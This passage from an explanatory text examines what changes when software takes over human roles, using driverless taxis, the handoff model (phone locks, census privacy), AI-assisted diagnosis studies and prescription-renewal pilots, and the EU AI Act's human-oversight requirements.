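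The researchers work for an institute that insurers fund, which has less reason than Waymo to flatter the results. Their comparison relied partly on judgment, because Waymo must report even trivial contact and they had to decide from each description whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Waymo's own analysis also favors its cars. It found 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, as Fortune reported in November 2026. We can't tell from either result how safe another company's cars are, or how Waymo's would perform on roads where they don't yet drive.

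These cars still hand some decisions to people. When a Waymo car encounters a situation its software may not handle well, such as a lorry blocking the street, it can send a question to a remote worker, who answers it or suggests a route. Waymo says that these workers don't steer the car and that the car remains responsible for driving safely while it waits. The company told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time, for a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars. This handoff is much easier than a Level 3 takeover because the car can usually wait for an answer and nobody has to regain control at 70 mph.

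Remote help can still fail if many cars need it at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off thousands of traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request to a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. There were so many requests that replies were delayed, and waiting cars blocked junctions.

Stopping is also not always safest. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. A human driver who felt the impact might have got out to look before moving the car. Cruise lost its California permits, and General Motors stopped funding its taxi business the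 following year.

Freeways make the problem harder, because a car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind, as the two Teslas were. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Several had driven into a section closed for construction, and one had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. According to Fortune, Waymo said nobody had crashed or been hurt, and it suspended driverless freeway trips nationwide for the second time that year. Its taxis kept running on city streets, where they gave more than half a million rides a week. By the end of the month, Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to the motoring site Carscoops.

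A human driver who ignored the patrol cars would have received a ticket. Since July 2026, California police have been able to give a driverless car's company a notice when the car breaks a traffic law, and the company has to pass it on to the state regulator.

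## 2019–2026: The handoff model and what replacing a component does to values

When a company replaces a taxi driver with software, passengers still get home, but the police have to send traffic tickets to someone else. Deirdre Mulligan and Helen Nissenbaum designed their handoff model to find side effects like this. They argue that a new component can do the old one's job just as well and still change a system's ethics and politics. In *The Concept of Handoff as a Model for Ethical Analysis and Design*, they say they aim to draw attention to changes that people might otherwise overlook.

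### The five elements

An analyst compares the old and new arrangements under five headings. The first is the function, including how the system performs it. A hospital that recorded only the prescribed rate would see no difference between counting drops and using a pump.

The second heading is the components, both human and technical. Replacing one often adds others that nobody planned for, such as the staff who maintain a smart pump's drug library. The third is how the components engage, or where they connect. Nurses had to go to the patient's bedside to count drops, whereas the pump's alarm alerts them.

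The fourth heading is the mode of action, the way one component acts on another. A road sign, a speed bump and a limiter in the engine can all keep a car to 20 mph. The sign informs the driver, the bump makes speeding unpleasant, and the limiter removes the choice. An ambulance driver can ignore the sign and put up with the bump, but can't drive faster than the limiter allows.

The last is the trigger, the reason for the change. A hospital that buys pumps after a dosing accident will probably set them up differently from one that buys them to employ fewer nurses.

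The analyst also has to decide how much to count as part of the system. Wong (2020) notes in *Values by Design Imaginaries* that the system could be a single product or everything around it.

### What the model took from older work

Mulligan and Nissenbaum drew on social studies of technology and on research into the values that designers build into products. A well-known example from the first field is the sociologist Bruno Latour's 1992 essay about replacing a porter with a hydraulic door closer. Both keep out the draught, but the door closer makes people push hard to get in, and small children and frail old people may not be strong enough.

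Researchers had long disagreed about where such effects come from. *Computer based Information Systems and Managers' Work* describes the view that people inevitably build social values into a technology to bring about a particular outcome. Critics replied that this view left out the technology itself and the economic and social forces that designers can't control. Analysts can use the handoff model without settling the dispute, because it treats people, devices and institutions all as components.

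### Locking a phone

Mulligan and Nissenbaum illustrate the model with phone locks, whose purpose is to let the owner in and keep other people out. Without a lock, the owner's only protection is to keep hold of the phone. *Adversary Models for Mobile Device Authentication* (2020) classifies ways of proving identity, and in its terms a passcode adds something the owner knows, while a fingerprint or face adds something the owner is.

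Wong lists three differences that Mulligan and Nissenbaum found between unlocking a phone with a passcode and with a face. A passcode is much easier to share, the owner chooses it, and the phone can check whether it matches exactly, whereas the phone can only estimate whether a face is the right one.

Apple says its devices make that judgment by converting a scan of the face into a mathematical representation and comparing it with a stored one. Two scans are never quite identical, so the phone's maker now has to decide how close a match must be. A looser standard locks out fewer owners but lets in more strangers.

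The table combines these differences with some further consequences that follow from them.

| | No lock | Passcode | Fingerprint or face |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Keeps hold of the phone | Chooses a secret, remembers it and can share it | Registers a finger or face and can't choose a new one if somebody copies it |
| Maker | Doesn't control who gets in | Sets the length of the code and the number of guesses | Also provides the sensor, protects the stored data and decides what counts as a match |
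| Attacker | Picks up the phone | Watches, guesses or demands the code | May also copy the finger or face, or force the owner to present it |

On Apple's devices, the fingerprint reader supplemented the passcode more than it replaced it. Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords* explains that the user still needs a passcode, which remains the basis for encrypting the data. Because people type the passcode less often, they can more easily tolerate a long one. The fingerprint reader gave attackers another way in, but it could also lead people to choose passcodes that were harder to guess.

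The change also affected what police could demand. In 2014, a Virginia court held that a suspect did not have to reveal a phone's passcode, because the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from having to testify against themselves. But it did not extend this protection to the suspect's fingerprint, according to Security Boulevard's *The PIN is Mightier Than the Face* (2025). Federal appeals courts have since disagreed about fingerprints. In *Fooling Face Recognition with Infrared Light*, the security expert Bruce Schneier gave the legal difference between passcodes and fingerprints as a reason to welcome a new way of disabling the iPhone's fingerprint reader.

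Any lock can also get in the way of sharing. For *Goldilocks and the Two Mobile Devices*, researchers interviewed 20 people who owned both a smartphone and a tablet. The participants wanted about half their apps to work even when the device was locked, and 14 preferred having extra controls for sharing over having only the existing locks. Unlocking a phone so a child can play a game also lets the child read the owner's messages, while locking the whole phone prevents both.

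Apple soon used fingerprint and face checks to approve payments as well as unlock phones, and it lets other companies' apps use them too. When Apple replaced the fingerprint reader with face recognition on the iPhone X, companies such as Amazon and PayPal had to support the new method or their customers would lose the quick login, according to Biometric Update's *iPhone X’s Face ID forces Apple partners to adopt face recognition*. Apple's choice of hardware prompted this change, whatever the companies thought of face recognition.

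### From secret swaps to published noise

Abdu and colleagues applied all five elements to the US Census Bureau's change of privacy method. Census figures determine how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives. They also affect electoral boundaries and how the government distributes at least $675 billion a year, according to a team that worked on the new method (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022), in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*).

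From 1990 to 2010, the Bureau relied mainly on swapping records between households. It had to keep the details secret because an attacker who knew them might be able to undo the swaps. As a result, outsiders couldn't check how well the method worked or how much it distorted the figures.

Abdu and colleagues identify three triggers for the change. The first was the invention of differential privacy by computer scientists in 2006, which gave the Bureau an alternative. The second was growing evidence that attackers could use faster computers and other data to identify people in published statistics. In 2000, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney had shown that postcode, birth date and gender were enough to identify almost 90% of people in the 1990 census. The third was a fashion for solving social problems with computer science.

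### What epsilon controls

Differential privacy limits how much one person's answers can affect the published results. Suppose two versions of the census data, x and x′, differ only in one person's record. In the simplest form of differential privacy, any set of possible results E must satisfy

P(M(x) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) ∈ E)

where M is the process that adds random noise and P is the probability of getting a result in E. The parameter ε, or epsilon, sets the limit. If it is zero, the results must be equally likely whatever the person answered. A higher epsilon allows more accurate figures but gives less protection.

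For example, suppose an attacker knows everyone's answers except Alice's and thinks there is a 50% chance that she gave a particular answer. With an epsilon of 0.1, the published figures can raise the attacker's confidence to 52.5% at most. With an epsilon of 1 the maximum is 73%, and with 10 it is more than 99.99%.

The Bureau used a variant that allows a very small departure from this limit, and set a total epsilon of 19.61 for the data used to redraw electoral districts. At that level, the limit alone gives Alice almost no guaranteed protection. Her actual risk may be much lower, because the limit describes the worst case, and Abowd and colleagues warn that a single value of epsilon gives a very incomplete picture of the protection. But the Bureau acknowledged that it had needed values far higher than the inventors of differential privacy had in mind.

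The mathematics can't determine the right epsilon, because somebody has to decide how much privacy to give up for accuracy. A policy committee at the Bureau made that decision. According to Abowd and colleagues, the committee generally asked for the least privacy loss that would still keep the data useful enough.

### Which counts stayed exact

The Bureau also chose which counts to keep exact, and in doing so chose whose uses of the data mattered most. Exact counts are hard to reconcile with differential privacy, since a figure with no noise would need an infinite epsilon. For 2020, the Bureau kept each state's total population exact but altered the counts for every smaller area, including census blocks, whose exact populations it had previously published. It rejected a request from the National Congress of American Indians to keep state-level figures for tribal areas exact.

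The change also shifted influence among experts. Bureau statisticians had made many detailed decisions about which records to swap and which tables to withhold. Differential privacy required fewer, more abstract decisions, such as how to divide the permitted privacy loss among the published figures. Computer scientists who understood the method joined the design work and the advisory groups. Demographers and political advocates found that their knowledge of the census was no longer enough to understand how the Bureau protected the data.

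### Why openness did not bring trust

The Bureau could publish its new method without weakening the protection, as long as it kept the actual random numbers secret. It released the source code and six sets of trial data, which showed what the method would have done to the 2010 census. It also held workshops and consulted tribal leaders.

This helped in some ways. People who used the trial data discovered that one step was distorting it badly. That step took impossible results created by the random noise, such as a place with minus 48 people, and turned them into ordinary whole numbers. The Bureau also chose a much higher epsilon after users complained about accuracy.

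But many users had treated earlier census figures as exact. When they learned about the noise, they also learned that the Bureau had been altering its data for decades, and some lost confidence in the old figures as well as the new ones.

The Bureau also withheld the file that outside experts most wanted. It contained the noisy figures from before the clean-up, which would have let them estimate the errors properly. The Bureau worried that publishing a second set of figures would confuse people about which set was true. More than 50 researchers, technologists and city officials asked for the file in 2021, and in April 2023 the Bureau released a version based on the 2010 trial data.

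Other people couldn't use what the Bureau did release. The National Congress of American Indians complained in 2022 that the consultations had been too technical to be meaningful. Abdu and colleagues conclude that published material needs trusted experts in the affected communities who can explain it. They also argue that the focus on epsilon drew attention away from earlier decisions, such as what confidentiality should mean and which counts should stay exact.

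Some of the distrust might have arisen with any method. The census took place in a presidential election year, after a dispute over whether to ask about citizenship. Alabama sued the Bureau in 2021, alleging it had deliberately skewed the data, and critics accused it of helping both the Trump administration and the Democrats. Abdu and colleagues studied one census through public documents, so they can't separate the effects of openness from those of the political climate.

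### Three kinds of automated car

The model can also compare several possible replacements for the same component. Jake Goldenfein, Mulligan and Nissenbaum, later joined by Wendy Ju, considered driver-assist cars, fully driverless cars and connected cars. Forlano (2019) points out that the different names for automated cars sometimes refer to competing technical systems. Goldenfein and colleagues argue that the car's interface largely determines how each design affects its user's privacy, autonomy and responsibility.

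The table shows how such a comparison might work. Its entries are illustrations, not findings from their paper.

| Design | Privacy | Autonomy | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver-assist car, which a person supervises | A camera may monitor the driver's eyes | The driver can overrule the car but has to keep watching the road | Mostly stays with the driver |
| Driverless car, run by a company | The company may record each trip | The passenger can sleep, but the company decides where the car may go | The company answers for the driving |
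| Connected car, which exchanges data with other cars and the road | Outsiders may be able to track the car | A traffic system may influence its speed or route | May be split between the driver, the maker and whoever runs the network |

The same component can help one value and harm another. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes may prevent a crash, but it reduces privacy, and after a crash its recording could help show that the driver was to blame. The designs can also overlap, since a driverless car may be connected too.

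### Simulated people in policymaking

Some researchers want to use large language models to simulate members of the public, so that officials can try out a policy before adopting it. In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) cite Mulligan and Nissenbaum when they warn that this could move authority from accountable policymakers to the people who build and commission the simulations.

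The mode of action helps explain their concern, though they don't work through the five elements. At a public hearing, residents can argue with officials and correct a misunderstanding. In a simulation, somebody else decides which scenarios to run and which outcomes to measure, and the officials see the results. Residents who object may have to challenge the model's assumptions, which few of them have the technical knowledge to do.

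The purpose can also change. Luo and colleagues give the example of a simulated immigrant population, which a government could use to design better services or to find the most effective way of keeping people out. The simulation's accuracy would be hard to check because nobody can observe what would have happened under a policy that was never adopted, and historical records may not help much if they reflect past discrimination.

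Luo and colleagues would require that the people being simulated help choose the scenarios and outcomes and be able to formally contest the results. They also want independent checks and a public record of who made each important choice. But they are warning about what might happen, and don't describe a case in which a simulation took authority from policymakers. The effect would also depend on what the simulation replaced, since it could be worse than a public hearing but better than officials guessing.

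### Does the model predict anything?

The objections and replies from here on are inferences from these cases, not published positions. Mulligan and Nissenbaum's claim could be true simply by definition, because if a function includes how a system works, any component that works differently changes the function. The claim is more informative if it is about purpose, and the phone locks support this version, in which two systems can serve the same purpose equally well and still treat people differently.

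Even so, the five elements help an analyst decide where to look, but not predict what they will find. Abdu and colleagues published their study in 2024, when the disputes over the census were already well known. If openness had increased trust, they could have used the same five elements to explain that too. A better test would be to have analysts write down their predictions before a change, then see whether they are more accurate than those of people using an ordinary list of risks.

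A defender could answer that the model is meant to help people notice changes, which doesn't require forecasting them. If using the model had led the Bureau to ask tribal governments which counts they needed before choosing a method, the model would have been useful even if nobody could have predicted their answers. This defence is reasonable, but it makes a successful analysis after the event only weak evidence for the model.

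### Who chooses the values, and what about gains?

The result also depends on which values the analyst chooses. The three that Goldenfein and colleagues emphasise concern the person using the car. They don't include the safety of pedestrians or the chance for a blind person to travel alone, and adding either could make driverless cars look much better.

Wong used the model to study how designers at large technology companies deal with ethical problems, and let them say which values came up in their work instead of starting with a fixed list. One designer described trying to make a workplace program friendlier by adding a message that suggested workers get a cup of coffee when they had finished their tasks. An executive at a client company complained, because managers didn't want their staff taking breaks. The workers saw the message, but the managers decided whether to buy the program. An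 analyst who interviewed only the managers might have recorded the message as a fault.

Other methods of ethical analysis have this problem too, but an analyst can state which people and values the study covers so that others can see what is missing.

The five elements don't favour the old component, and Abdu and colleagues do record gains, such as privacy protection that outsiders can verify. But the elements don't show how to weigh gains against losses. An analyst could list everything lost when nurses stopped counting drops and never mention that the pump was far more consistent. To decide whether to buy the pump, a hospital also needs error rates and a view about how much each value matters. It must examine the old method as carefully as the new one. For example, some people who objected to noise in the 2020 census had been relying on swapped records without knowing it.

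Much of this was familiar before 2020 from Latour's door closer and from Dekker and Woods's criticism of Fitts's list. Mulligan and Nissenbaum add a set of headings that people without training in sociology can apply to both the old arrangement and the new one. The trigger is a particularly useful heading because it can show that a company changed its system under pressure from another company, as the app makers did.

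It is hard to tell how well the model works for people who didn't help develop it. Mulligan co-authored the census and car studies and chaired Wong's dissertation committee. Luo and colleagues work at the University of California, Berkeley, where Mulligan is a professor.

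## 2020–2026: AI in diagnosis and treatment

Hospitals and clinics have begun to give AI systems work that used to need a doctor's judgment, such as reading a breast scan or renewing a prescription. The AI may advise a clinician, sort cases so that some get less human attention, or act alone. The table outlines who can notice a mistake under each arrangement and who is liable for it. The details vary by country, and courts have decided few cases.

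| Arrangement | Who must notice an error? | Who is liable? |
|---|---|---|
| AI advises a clinician | The clinician, while making the decision | Usually the clinician or the hospital |
| AI sorts cases | Whoever still looks at the low-priority cases | Usually the hospital or screening programme |
| AI acts alone | Whoever audits the results, or the patient | The maker, if it has accepted liability; otherwise often unclear |

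### Wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or the absence of an alert, without enough checking. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) measured it in 27 radiologists, who rated how suspicious 50 breast X-rays looked. They saw suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

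*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The experiment shows that even experts can be misled, but not how often this happens in practice, because a real product would be wrong much less often and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings.

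Doctors can also trust people too much. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. But a faulty program can mislead far more doctors than a bad human adviser can, because hundreds of hospitals may use it.

An AI system can also mislead by giving no warning. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 sets of breast images with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, they typically found 71% without its help and 39% with it. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so these figures are a poor guide to ordinary screening.

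### Language models as advisers

Large language models can discuss a whole case and explain their conclusions, which makes their advice more useful but harder to check. A radiologist can look again at a spot that a program has marked, but a doctor may have to work through the case again to check a proposed diagnosis.

In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked on written cases, some with access to the language model GPT-4. Sánchez reports that the doctors with access scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish whether the doctors didn't ask for help in a way that produced GPT-4's best answers or rejected some of those answers.

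Doctors can also accept advice they should reject. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. They worked on six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's advice on three cases. About 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician, and those given the flawed advice reasoned significantly less well. The trial shows that training doesn't eliminate the problem, but because every participant had been trained, it can't show whether training reduces it.

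Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured both the benefit and the danger of an AI assistant that listened to consultations and displayed possible diagnoses. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, some of them with the assistant. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and their answers included the right one 75% of the time with the assistant and 62% without it.

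The assistant also ran in the background during the other consultations, where the doctors couldn't see it. This let the researchers count how often doctors made the same mistake as the AI without having seen its suggestion. When the AI was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 56% of the time if they could see its suggestion and 39% if they couldn't. Without this comparison, all the shared mistakes might have been attributed to the AI. The difference of 17 percentage points was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance. The comparison probably favoured the assistant in one respect, because the doctors without it could not look anything up. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

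There is less evidence from real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which some patients used a chatbot before they saw a specialist. To see whether specialists were copying the chatbot's assessments, the researchers compared their notes on patients who had used it with their notes on those who hadn't, and a statistical test found little difference. This suggests that the specialists weren't copying the assessments wholesale, but the researchers didn't insert wrong advice, so the trial doesn't show how specialists would have responded to it.

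A doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following an AI system's wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one. Negligence depends largely on what doctors customarily do, and Sánchez points out that using AI is not yet customary. In September 2026, the medical ethicist Daniel Sokol wrote that the body handling negligence claims for the NHS in England had received its first claims in which AI was a possible factor.

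### The nurses who made Sepsis Watch usable

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs, and patients do better if treated early. In 2018, the emergency department at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina began using Sepsis Watch, a machine-learning system that estimates each patient's risk from the hospital's records. Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied its introduction in *Repairing Innovation* (2020).

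Emergency doctors already received more alerts than they could attend to, so Duke sent the sepsis risk scores to nurses on its rapid response team. A nurse watched the scores on a tablet and called the doctor about high-risk patients. The doctor then decided whether to treat them for sepsis.

Passing on a score was difficult because the nurse was calling a busy doctor about a patient whom the doctor had seen and the nurse had not, and because nurses don't usually tell doctors what to diagnose. So the nurses read the patient's chart before calling, tried to choose a good moment, and worded the message so that it didn't sound like criticism. Elish and Watkins call this repair work, because it mended the disruption the new system had caused in the department's routines.

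Hospital records don't normally include these tasks. If a hospital installed the same software but its nurses lacked the time or skill to do this work, its doctors might ignore the scores. Elish and Watkins relied on interviews and observation at one hospital, so they can't say how much the nurses' work improved patients' health.

Repair work can't make up for a poor model. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted another sepsis predictor, the Epic Sepsis Model, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had not recognised how badly it performed because they saw one alert at a time. To discover such a problem, a hospital has to assign someone to collect the results for many patients.

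Regulators don't necessarily do that job. Cohen explains in *Shifting Tasks, Shifting Baselines* that most AI medical devices reach the American market because they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device, and the maker often doesn't have to run a clinical trial. Reports of harm from these devices also lack important data.

### Does using AI weaken doctors' skills?

Pilots lose some precision when an autopilot does most of the flying, and researchers have looked for a similar effect in doctors who use AI for colonoscopies. In a colonoscopy, the doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen, and in many randomised trials doctors found adenomas in more patients when they used it.

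Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors performed without AI after they had started using it. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021, then used it on some days and not others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

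The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to the AI's help become less focused and less motivated without it.

The study was observational, so something else could have caused the drop. In January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the freed capacity to see patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors might have looked less carefully, or the new patients might have had fewer adenomas. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study didn't record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly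 affects what they find.

Two other results in the study are also reasons for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when the AI was on, still below the rate before the centres had it. A loss of unaided skill would not by itself explain that, but a change in patients or workload could. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested for a lasting effect in a Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then after its removal, and counted the patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

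| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither they nor the experienced doctors did significantly better or worse after it was removed than before they had used it, but the trial doesn't rule out a modest fall of about five percentage points for the experienced doctors.

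Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies measured different things. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, and the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Both results could be right if doctors relax while they expect help and recover when they know none is coming. The problem would then be more a lapse of attention than a loss of skill, and it would matter most in a clinic where the AI is only sometimes available.

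### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could be used to select which mammograms needed a second reader. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

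If a tenth of mammograms score 10, this arrangement needs an average of 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, or 45% fewer. The reduction in the trial was 44%. The radiologists also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0.

To find out what the radiologists had missed, the researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it.

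Before seeing the results, the researchers decided that the AI arrangement would pass if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than usual. The rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the arrangement passed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the research team's announcement, describes the result as fewer missed cancers. The count was lower, at 82 compared with 93, but a difference of that size could easily be chance, so the trial does not establish that radiologists missed fewer cancers. It does show that they could do much less reading without missing many more.

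Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. The trial calculates it as

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

With AI, this is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or about 80%. Most of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening. Some of these may have grown too slowly to ever cause harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. The trial didn't measure how often this happened, or whether fewer women died. The share of healthy women who correctly got a clear result was 98.5% in both groups.

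MASAI is good evidence that a planned division of work can succeed. The AI selected the mammograms that would benefit most from a second reader, but at least one radiologist still looked at every mammogram. The researchers also set a limit for acceptable harm in advance and waited two years to see whether the arrangement exceeded it. The trial measured how radiologists and AI performed together, so the results already include the effect of any automation bias. However, the results come from one country and one AI system, and a programme that let the AI clear low-risk mammograms alone would need its own trial.

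If the only radiologist to read a mammogram misses a cancer, no colleague can catch it. In Sweden, a patient can claim compensation from the care provider's insurance for an avoidable injury without proving negligence. This makes it less important to decide whether the radiologist, the AI or the decision to use one reader was at fault. In countries where patients have to prove negligence, the lone reader could become the obvious person to sue.

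### An eye test that needs no eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye and eventually cause blindness. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a system that detects this damage without a specialist. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either seeing an eye doctor or repeating the test in a year.

Sánchez reports that in a trial of 900 people with diabetes, the system detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. If a clinic tested 1,000 patients, 100 of whom had the disease, the system would correctly refer about 87 of them, miss about 13, and unnecessarily refer about 84 people without it.

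An eye doctor will soon discover the unnecessary referrals, but nobody is due to examine the 13 missed patients until their next test, unless their sight gets worse first. When AI acts alone, only the patients it refers get a second opinion, so its most dangerous errors are also the hardest to detect. Yet many people with diabetes don't get regular eye tests, and for them a test that misses 13% of cases is much better than none.

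The maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the system's errors and carries malpractice insurance. Its founder, the eye doctor Michael Abràmoff, has argued that a family doctor who can't interpret the photographs shouldn't have to answer for the diagnosis. The American Medical Association has said that makers of autonomous systems should accept this liability. The company's commitment, like Mercedes's promise about Drive Pilot, applies when people use the product properly. The clinic still has to take good photographs and make sure that a patient with a referral sees an eye doctor.

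### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah allowed the company Doctronic to test an AI system that renews prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the test as the first state-approved programme in the country to let AI legally take part in renewal decisions. State and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals. Utah waived its own requirements, and the FDA signalled that it wouldn't intervene, according to AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

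A patient answers the chatbot's questions online, and the system either recommends renewing the prescription or passes the case to a doctor. It covers about 190 common drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* limits the system to renewing what a licensed professional has already prescribed, for up to 90 days at a time. The system can't change a treatment or handle controlled drugs.

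The pilot has three phases. In the first, a doctor must authorise every request. In the second, the company will check 10% of cases, and in the third it will check a random sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, so the AI had not yet acted alone.

Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of these recommendations. When a doctor asked for more information instead of agreeing, a second doctor looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate. The AI passed the other 28% of requests to a doctor, and reviewers thought 31% of these referrals were too cautious.

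The 97% figure is less impressive than it sounds. The company asked for a second opinion only when the first doctor had doubts, so the second review could raise the rate of agreement but never lower it. The doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention another drug, the AI and both doctors could all miss it, much as the order, the package and the scan repeated one mistake in the Septra overdose. The state has begun an independent review. In its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also considered whether to require the system to consult the patient's existing health record.

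On these figures, 1,000 requests would lead to 720 recommendations for renewal, about 22 of which would satisfy neither doctor. Many of the 22 might be harmless, but a 10% check in the second phase would pick up only about two of the 22. The check can show how often the system goes wrong, but it can't protect most of the affected patients. A pharmacist still dispenses the drug and might notice a problem, but may assume that somebody has already reviewed the renewal.

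Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could adjust the system to approve more requests, since doctors had found many referrals too cautious. This change carries little risk while doctors review everything. Once doctors no longer review everything, it would mean fewer unnecessary referrals, which a doctor sees and corrects, but more wrong approvals, which may go straight to the pharmacy.

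Doctors also object to how Utah made the decision. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reports that none of the five AI specialists who oversee the programme is a doctor. The head of the state's medical licensing board said he and his colleagues learned about the programme from the news. The board is supposed to help decide who may practise medicine in the state, but had no part in deciding whether a machine could do some of that work. In the spring, its members called on the state to halt the pilot. Utah continued it, but set up a joint working group with the board.

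About three months into the pilot, the state office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. It also said it had no robust evidence of benefits, because it planned to measure most of them later. Doctronic argues that many people stop taking their medicine because renewing a prescription is too much trouble. If so, a fair comparison should include patients who would otherwise go without medicine, as well as patients whose doctor reviews each renewal carefully.

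Utah has since extended the experiment. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, reported in October that it also included pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on.

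## 2022–2026: People who supervise AI decisions and AI agents

In the first phase of Utah's pilot, a doctor must approve every prescription renewal that the AI recommends. Many AI laws have a similar requirement. Legislators expect the person who can approve or stop a decision to catch the machine's mistakes and to be held responsible for any that get through. But the supervisor may be unable to catch the mistakes and still be held responsible for them, which makes the supervisor a moral crumple zone.

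### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest rules for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for certain sensitive uses, such as recruitment and border control (Annex III), and systems in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices (Annex I). Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The table lists the abilities the overseer should have alongside difficulties from earlier cases.

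| The overseer should be able to | A difficulty |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice when it behaves unexpectedly | Clinicians who saw one sepsis alert at a time didn't notice how many were false |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Doctors with 20 hours of AI training still reasoned worse after flawed advice |
| Interpret the output correctly | The Therac-25 displayed a low dose during a massive overdose |
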